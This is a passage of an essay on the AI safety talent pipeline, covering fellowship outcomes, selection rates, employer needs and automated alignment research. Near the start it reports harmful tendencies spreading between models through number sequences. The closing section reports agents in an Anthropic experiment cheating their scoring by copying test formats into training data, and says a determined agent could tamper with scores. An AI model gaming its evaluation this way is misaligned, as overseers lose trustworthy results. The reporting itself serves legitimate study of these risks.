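| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food and travel support | Small teams who take one project through to publication |

Neither lab requires a PhD, but OpenAI asks for letters of reference, which may be harder for a software engineer to get than for a doctoral student. OpenAI's fellows receive credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems.

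More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's fellowship programme since early 2025, and Anthropic says that over 65 percent of them have published work from it. Business Today gave a higher share, over 80 percent, for earlier cohorts. The difference may be because the newest fellows haven't finished their papers, the two figures count different kinds of output, or the standard has slipped as the programme has grown. In one fellowship project, a model that had been given a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The team found that harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, as long as both models started from the same base model.

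Anthropic also says that over 35 percent of past fellows joined the company to work full time on safety. For them the fellowship was in effect a four-month job trial, which gives an unknown engineer a much better chance to prove herself than an interview does. It also gives Anthropic the first chance to hire them. Business Today lists further tracks in reinforcement learning and in ML systems and performance. The skills used in these tracks are just as useful for capabilities work.

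### What MATS reports about its alumni

MATS has the longest record of any of the fellowships. It trained 446 fellows in its first four years. It now runs three rounds a year with about 120 fellows each, or about 360 fellows a year. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026.

MATS said in its call for summer 2026 applications that about 80 percent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10 percent have co-founded AI safety start-ups, but it did not explain there how it arrived at these figures. For an earlier report, MATS used surveys and interviews to follow up, about five months later, with people who stayed for the extension phase in 2024. It found that 61 percent were working full time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing some safety-related work. A third were doing independent research, which may mean living on a grant while looking for a job.

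MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 answers, a little over a quarter of the 446 alumni if it wrote to all of them. MATS warns that the people who answered were probably the engaged and successful ones. Its analysis covers 106 of them, in groups as small as four people. The results are hard to use because the table puts 83 to 100 percent of each group at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives 50 to 80 percent or more. The table also puts at least half of every group at a frontier lab, so the two categories must overlap a good deal.

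In the survey, 32 alumni thought MATS had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three are about getting noticed, and together they received 75 mentions. If MATS mainly helps people get noticed, it may change who gets the existing jobs more than it increases the number of capable researchers. The survey can't show whether this is true, because people tend to credit whatever came just before their success.

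### Self-selection and the counterfactual effect

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. An 80 percent figure alone doesn't measure this. People who apply to MATS already want to work in AI safety, and MATS then picks those it thinks most likely to succeed, so many of them would have entered the field anyway. The same self-selection affects every stage of the route.

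Two hypothetical fellowships show how much this matters. Each spends $60,000 per person on 100 people, and two years later 80 of them work in AI safety.

| Invented numbers | Fellowship that picks determined applicants | Fellowship that picks undecided applicants |
|---|---|---|
| In safety work two years later | 80 | 80 |
| Would have been there without the fellowship | 70 | 20 |
| Additional people in the field | 10 | 60 |
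| Cost of each additional person | $600,000 | $100,000 |

Both could truthfully advertise an 80 percent success rate. The first may still be worth the money if it makes its fellows better researchers or gets them started sooner. If each of the 70 would otherwise have entered the field a year later, it has added 70 years of work.

In its winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked fellows what they might otherwise have done that winter. Twenty-four percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 percent said the same with a mentor, and 21 percent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows could choose more than one answer, so at most 37 percent expected to be doing alignment research anyway. This suggests that MATS had a fairly large effect on how they spent the winter. The survey doesn't show where they would have been two years later, and the applicants of 2026,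 who face much more competition, may be more determined to work on alignment.

One participant's outcome can also matter more than the average. Marius Hobbhahn, who went through MATS and now mentors there, says Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If he is right, one fellow's change of direction led to an organisation that now employs others. Founders can't observe what would have happened without the programme either, but they know what they were planning before it.

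MATS could measure its effect better than most programmes because it ranks its applicants. In summer 2026 about 600 people reached the last stage. Mentors then ranked their applicants, made offers to the top names and put others on a waiting list. The last people to get an offer and the first to miss one should be very similar. If MATS followed up 60 people from each group a year later, it could easily distinguish a 60-percentage-point difference between the groups from a 10-point one, but not a 10-point difference from no difference. It would have to keep track of people it had turned down and persuade them to reply.

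Such a comparison would still understate what fellowships achieve as a group, because someone who narrowly misses MATS may well get into Astra or LASR Labs. It would measure what MATS adds beyond the next-best programme. It would also cover only the fellows who barely got in, and they may gain more or less than the strongest ones.

### Whom the route serves

Most people on this route are students or early in their careers. Nearly half of the MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 were studying for a degree. At ARENA in 2026, 12 of the 26 participants had or were working towards a doctorate, and only four had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers. Eight were already in AI safety work or a fellowship when they arrived. ARENA's earlier courses had more mid-career software engineers.

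Recruitment explains part of this. ARENA deliberately advertises in narrow channels, such as its mailing list and the 80,000 Hours job board, to find people who already know something about AI safety. Short lead times also matter. Successful applicants to ARENA had about six weeks to prepare for the move to London, and those accepted by OpenAI had about seven weeks before their fellowship began. That is easy for a doctoral student with a sympathetic supervisor, but not for an engineer who has a mortgage and must give three months' notice.

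The selection rules also favour people whose research is already close to the field. MATS published the formula it used for the empirical track in summer 2026, after language models had marked the applications:

score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

R is the mark for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. T is 50 percent ML engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics. The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's experience matches the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

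Suppose two invented applicants are marked out of 10. A doctoral student in ML gets 6 for research, 7 for ML engineering, 5 for software engineering, 6 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills, which gives her an overall score of 6.07. A security engineer gets 6 for research, 3 for ML engineering, 9 for software engineering, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. She scores 5.87 overall if her experience counts as a direct match, but 4.67 if it counts as distant. Her 9 for software engineering adds little because that subject makes up only about a tenth of the total.

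MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no ML experience. It may be right to discount research in distant fields, given the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found. But the size of the discount depends on which projects people apply for, so a security engineer can avoid most of it by applying for projects on security.

*AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* makes a different complaint, that almost all entry programmes train researchers, although most people in the field agree that research is not its most neglected career. Even an engineer who would be happy maintaining other people's test systems has to present herself as an aspiring researcher to get through most of these programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests a grid that sorts programmes by track and by how ready applicants should be, so that organisations can direct rejected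 applicants to something that suits them. Its author filled in the grid with Claude's help and admits that any programme's placement is debatable.

### Offers for people in mid-career

Some field-builders have aimed programmes at experienced professionals. Anthropic's first call for fellows, for a cohort starting in March 2025, targeted mid-career technical professionals. Arkose advised such people individually until it ran out of money in 2025. Security specialists now have the widest choice. M3, a paid fellowship for senior security specialists, grew out of the Generator Residency. The Heron AI Security Fellowship puts experienced specialists into small research teams for four months, mostly remotely, so they can try the work without moving house.

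Two residencies, Anthropic's and one at MATS, offer salaries closer to what senior people already earn. The MATS residency lasts 6 to 24 months and is for people ready to lead a research agenda of their own. According to Larkin, it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with no fixed limit on computing and up to $25,000 for moving. MATS will take at most 30 residents a year. It says it judges the quality of applicants' work and not their titles, but an engineer new to alignment is unlikely to have a long-term research agenda and will need a mentor first.

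Rodriguez's podcast appeal addresses people of any age who believe that superintelligence may be only a year or two away but haven't acted on it. She asks them to make a plan within the week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She used to hedge when people asked her whether to switch, because many of them were already doing important work, such as saving children's lives. She now asks even these people to stop, and says they can return to that work later. Hobbhahn could not persuade this group.

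Rodriguez takes her argument for haste from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, which Rodriguez discloses is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. If switching takes three months and only a year is left, a person has nine useful months, and each month of delay removes one of them, or 11 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends entirely on the assumption that only a year is left. On the much longer timelines given by AI Impacts' respondents, a month's delay matters very little, while leaving a good job for a hasty choice could do a lot of harm.

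Anyone who does share her timetable will find the usual route too slow. ARENA, a SPAR project and MATS would take about seven months back to back, and in practice there are gaps between them. By December 2026, MATS and LASR Labs had long since closed applications for their winter rounds, though Anthropic accepted applications all year. Larkin advises signing up for programmes' notifications about their next round. Rodriguez suggests an introductory course, then writing and side projects that employers can see. Her colleague Luca got his job at 80,000 Hours that way, after building a website that matched people with AI safety roles.

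Her other example is Anca Florescu, who had worked in operations at an education company for about 15 years before the AI adviser helped her. For people who find the whole decision too big, Rodriguez passes on advice from Calum Best, who took two years to move from global health to AI safety. He suggests starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading.

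## Is awareness the main obstacle?

Rodriguez, in urging people to apply for several jobs before Christmas, assumes that the field has room for them. Recent evidence suggests that employers have little room for most newcomers but badly want a few kinds of experienced people, many of whom have never thought of applying.

### More applicants than places

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of hiring documents, reports that many research fellowships accept under 3 percent of applicants, which makes them harder to get into than Ivy League universities. The figure comes from a personal count that was unpublished at the time. Programmes that publish their numbers are a little less selective. An unsigned analysis dated 10 May (MATS, 2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for that summer, a rate of about 5 percent. Pivotal puts the rate for its own research fellowship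 at around 3 percent and the rate at similar programmes between 1 and 5 percent. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) reports 35 percent more applications than the year before.

| Programme | Applicants | Places | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5.5% |
| ARENA, May and June 2026 | 571 | 27 | 4.7% |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |
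| Pivotal | not published | not published | around 3% |

People apply to several programmes, so these rates overstate how many never get in anywhere. The review expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, which implies about 45,000 applications if 5 percent succeed. If the average person sends five, then about 9,000 people applied and a quarter of them got a place. At a 3 percent success rate, 15 percent of applicants got a place. Five applications per person is a guess, because nobody seems to have counted individual applicants.

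The review also found that many fellowships leave places unfilled, so a lack of places can't be the whole explanation. Either the rejected applicants weren't good enough or the selectors missed the ones who were. Programmes with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and the review suggests that they probably lose promising people more or less at random.

The larger constraint is hiring after the fellowship. The 2025 headcount put the whole field at about 1,100 people, including non-technical staff. Hiring two thousand new graduates in one year would almost triple that number, and employers say they can't supervise that many.

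### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They worked at labs, non-profits, companies, think tanks and government bodies, and most led a team or had founded their organisation. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. He reports his impressions and rarely says how many interviewees held a view.

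His main finding is that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. One experienced researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and they must choose well. They most trust their own experience of working with the person, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Ordinary academic references help little because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

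This partly explains why the field hires through acquaintances. It also means that an excellent engineer from a bank is at a disadvantage that more information won't fix, because nobody in the field has worked with her. However, some large organisations had people with time to supervise but couldn't hire because of their internal rules on headcount.

The interviewees also described skills that candidates lack, of which research taste was the hardest to find. The others were navigating a large production codebase, coordinating with other teams, and writing code to suit its expected lifetime, such as a quick script for a one-day experiment but sturdier code for a system others will rely on. An experienced software engineer has most of these skills except research taste, while a recent doctoral graduate may have none.

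Frontier labs separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. The product work includes, for example, making a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding. It takes years of industry experience, outsiders can't practise it, and labs mostly give it to engineers they already employ. A senior engineer may therefore get into this work sooner by taking an ordinary engineering job at a lab than by doing a fellowship.

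The interviewees thought that AI was making entry harder for juniors. Some teams now use agents to write whole features. Senior engineers notice and correct the agents' bad designs, while junior engineers tend to build on them until somebody has to rewrite the code. Within two to five years, the organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can judge, plan and direct AI systems. These are managers' impressions, but they fit Hume's account of what Anthropic's performance engineers still do better than Claude.

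When a reader asked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 MATS report had turned out, the reply was that MATS had not expressly checked, but that they seemed to have pointed in the right direction. MATS also has an interest in some of the conclusions, because it runs fellowships and the report calls fellowships crucial to hiring and ends with a request for donations. Still, Teichman includes complaints about fellowships. Some employers said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

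### The roles that stay empty

Some jobs are hard to fill even though the field has thousands of applicants. 80,000 Hours put research managers first on its list of overlooked roles, which it drew up after talking to MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. Research managers keep projects on course and help researchers work well. They need some familiarity with the research, but a project manager or an executive coach may do the job better than a good researcher. People who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves, so few apply.

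Operations has a similar shortage of senior people, especially heads of operations. According to the April review, organisations can hire outsiders for jobs such as finance and law, but jobs such as running a fellowship need someone who knows the field. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who lack the commitment. Many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Some of this evidence comes from anecdotes and five unpublished interviews.

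Security is the technical specialism with the clearest shortage. According to the review, almost half of the jobs at AI labs on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for security skills, and in April 2026 very few programmes trained people for such jobs. Several have opened or expanded since, including the paid fellowship for senior specialists. The review adds that future demand depends on how much models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at hacking, change the work.

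This shortage has lasted. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 54 AI safety experts which groups they would like the field to approach more, given how hard each is to reach, and 19 answered. They ranked information security experts first, followed by academics in ML or computer science and promising ML doctoral students. Experienced Centre staff already knew the respondents, who filled in the survey quickly. Three years later the fellowships have plenty of doctoral students, but employers still lack security specialists and senior researchers.

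80,000 Hours says the field lacks founders, but the April review found no solid data showing a shortage and no incubator that had reported one. There are very few grantmakers. The review cites an estimate of 30 to 60 worldwide, who distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reaches a similar conclusion from conversations with employers, most of them small organisations. These employers want people who can take charge of work from the start, such as an engineer who can turn a vague request into a working system and help a colleague who is stuck. They will accept someone without years in AI safety who has an excellent record elsewhere, has thought seriously about AI risk, and can explain why the work matters to them. BlueDot says the biggest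 barrier for such people is a lack of context, and recommends its own free course to address it.

These sources agree, but their agreement is weak evidence because most of them depend partly on Kidd. He was the source for 80,000 Hours' list, guided Teichman's interviews, and commented on the April review, which warns that most of its content relies heavily on him and MATS. BlueDot's survey is separate, but it covers just over ten employers and also advertises a course. The shortage of senior people is probably real, since the 2023 respondents also wanted more of them, but nobody has measured its size.

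### Do the missing people know about the field?

A shortage of senior people could mean that they haven't heard of the jobs, that they know about them and don't want them, or that they apply without success. *AI safety is maturing*, a series of interviews with people who run AI safety organisations, supports the first explanation. Several interviewees thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field for most generalist jobs within weeks, while the judgement such a person brings takes years to acquire. If so, many people outside the field must be able to qualify, with a few weeks' reading, for jobs that have been vacant for months.

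But a reader who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to hear that such people were scarce, because the bootcamp has fairly large numbers of accomplished professionals who want to move into work like this, many of them generalists interested in AI safety. The reader asked for an introduction to the employers. These professionals already knew about the field, but they lacked someone to vouch for them or an employer who could evaluate a CV from another industry.

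Employers may also be searching too narrowly. According to the April review, there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. One reader called this astounding, since environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every American state. The author replied that such people exist but share no community or job title that recruiters could use to find them. Recruiters could solve this by approaching the movements directly, but the organisers might not want the work, and their experience might not help them choose between research agendas.

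Awareness is still part of the obstacle for security engineers, research managers and operations staff, but only in the sense that many don't know alignment has jobs for people like them. A junior ML researcher is much more likely to know about the fellowships already and to have an application pending.

### Two kinds of outreach

Broad publicity and a targeted search have different effects when places are short, and MATS's figures make it possible to estimate roughly how different. Suppose a fellowship ranks its applicants by a score that is only loosely related to how good they would be. If it accepts a share p of them, and quality follows a bell curve, the average fellow is better than the average applicant by

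r × φ(z) / p

standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between score and quality, z is the cut-off above which a share p of the curve lies, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. MATS found that everything in the application explained about a quarter of the differences in mentors' later ratings, although the figure ranged from 8 to 34 percent between rounds. A quarter corresponds to an r of 0.5.

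With 120 places and 2,200 applicants, the acceptance rate is 5.5%, and the average fellow is 1.01 standard deviations above the average applicant, at about the 84th percentile. If publicity doubled the number of applicants without changing the mix, the acceptance rate would halve, and the average fellow would be 1.15 standard deviations above the average applicant, at about the 88th percentile. That is a small gain from 2,200 more applications, nearly all of them unsuccessful, and there would be no additional fellows. The gain would be larger if selection is more accurate than estimated, which is possible because MATS could compare scores with ratings only for the people it had accepted.

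If a targeted search finds five people who can each supervise four fellows, and someone pays the stipends, the programme can take 140 people instead of 120, with the average fellow still at about the 84th percentile. A head of operations, a research manager or a grantmaker can have a similar effect by freeing researchers' time or funding a new group. The argument that awareness no longer matters is therefore strong for publicity that attracts more applicants of the usual kind, but weak for outreach to people who could create places.

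Few programmes have tried the second kind. Arkose approached mid-career researchers one at a time until it ran out of money. MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, but applicants still have to enter an open competition.

### Objections to recruiting more people

Some people drawn in by concern about AI may end up making it more powerful, because fellowships teach skills that capabilities work also uses. MATS's alumni survey doesn't show how many fellows go into capabilities work. If a tenth of 2,250 fellows did, those 225 people would be 0.04 percent of the 519,000 AI developers that CSET counted in the United States, or 2 percent of the staff of the four frontier labs that Glass.ai examined. If half of the remaining 2,025 worked on safety, the safety field would almost double. On numbers alone, recruiting looks worthwhile even if a considerable share of fellows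 go into capabilities work.

The number of people outreach recruits doesn't settle whether it does good, because a few people matter far more than the rest. Worry about AI was among the reasons for founding both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each has since done a great deal to speed up the technology. People who think this was a disaster can reasonably fear that outreach will lead another ambitious founder to do the same. Recruiters can lower this risk by looking for people whose move would add more to safety than to capabilities, such as security specialists and research managers, but they can't remove it, because better security and management also make a lab more successful.

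Critics also worry that fast growth lowers standards, bringing in fellows who run competent ML experiments but have little idea why AI might be dangerous. MATS's mentors, at least, have not seen a decline. In four successive rounds, they gave fellows an average of between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 and rated roughly a quarter to a third as high quality. However, mentors may compare fellows with others in the same round instead of with earlier rounds, and a mentor who wants experiments done will not lower a fellow's rating for never having thought about extinction. The ratings also stop before summer 2026.

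Stricter selection does not guarantee better people either. In three rounds, scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, helped to predict whom MATS admitted but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The test may still have been useful for excluding weak programmers, since few of them got in, but the analysis recommends giving it less weight. The more serious danger to standards is probably having too many juniors for each senior researcher, as Teichman's interviewees described, and recruiting senior people reduces it.

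Rejected applicants can also spend many hours applying. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), yeedrag reports spending 22 hours on one application to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, 2 on the programming test and 3 on a work test. yeedrag did not get an offer but reused many of the answers elsewhere. If every applicant in summer 2026 had spent 4 hours on the general form, and the 600 who reached the last stage had spent another 13, applicants would have spent about 140 hours in total per MATS offer.

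*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship*, a post from Pivotal with a calculator, argues that low acceptance rates put people off more than they should. A reader's own chances may be better than the average, and someone with free time loses little by trying. But the same reasoning discourages the people the field lacks, whose time is worth more. If applying takes 22 hours and the chance of acceptance is 5.5 percent, a student whose time is worth $30 an hour has reason to apply if she values a place at $12,000 or more. An engineer whose time is worth $150 an hour would have to value it at $60,000, which is far more than MATS pays for 12 weeks. Her chances may be better than a student's, but she has no way to know that in advance. Inviting her to skip the early stages would take the programme little effort and might persuade her to apply.

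Repeated rejection can also drive people away for good. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, examined rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, many of which the author and colleagues had received. Almost all advised people to apply again, and almost half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken its courses. The author points out that most applicants get the same letter, whether they narrowly missed a place, need more training, applied to the wrong kind of programme, or have little prospect of success.

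ML4Good, by contrast, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It offers a waiting list to applicants who narrowly missed a place and invites overqualified ones to teach. The advice to apply again has some support because returning applicants to MATS do better than first-timers. This is mainly because more of them get through the early stages. They may be better prepared, or perhaps only the stronger ones reapply. Neither the letters nor MATS's analysis shows how many people leave the field after a rejection.

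### Will AI do the work instead?

The remaining objection is that a person who starts retraining now may finish just as AI takes over the job. The best evidence on this comes from an Anthropic experiment published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models.

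Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the model, wrote it up, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to get the right answers from a stronger model.

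For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 1/3. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

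For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. Chen's team turned the ideas into code and scored them the same way. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

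The agents were also cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that each cost about $4 an hour to run, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the GPUs, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. An idea that worked on most tests but failed one scored zero, and a second attempt might have fixed it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck also raised it, whereas each fault had only about four human ideas. Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that researchers at frontier labs with more time might have done better.

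In another part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas, with instructions to try it properly before moving on, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets did about equally well, so the agents, given a clear target, did not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start. This counts against the prediction of the employers who told MATS that research taste would become more valuable. But people had already chosen the faults and the tests, and much of the taste is needed for those choices.

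Much of alignment has no such target. The method works when a test can show whether a fault is gone. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research becomes dangerous when flawed human judgement has to replace the test, because people can miss the agent's errors. Scalable oversight is a problem of this kind. Some faults have no test yet because they are new or appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on these and worry that it will fall behind progress in capabilities.

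Agents also need watching. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in ten it copied the format of the tests into its training data. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

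Something similar already works on a larger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covers only those ten faults.

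The results weaken the case for recruiting many people to test known fixes for known faults, which is what many short fellowship projects involve. The organisations in MATS's interviews expected demand for that work to decline within two to five years, and Anthropic's agents did some of it less than a year later. A newcomer who needs a year of courses and fellowships to become good at it may be too late. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. That would leave work for a psychologist who can turn a vague worry about manipulation into something measurable, and for a security engineer who can tell whether an agent has interfered with its own score.
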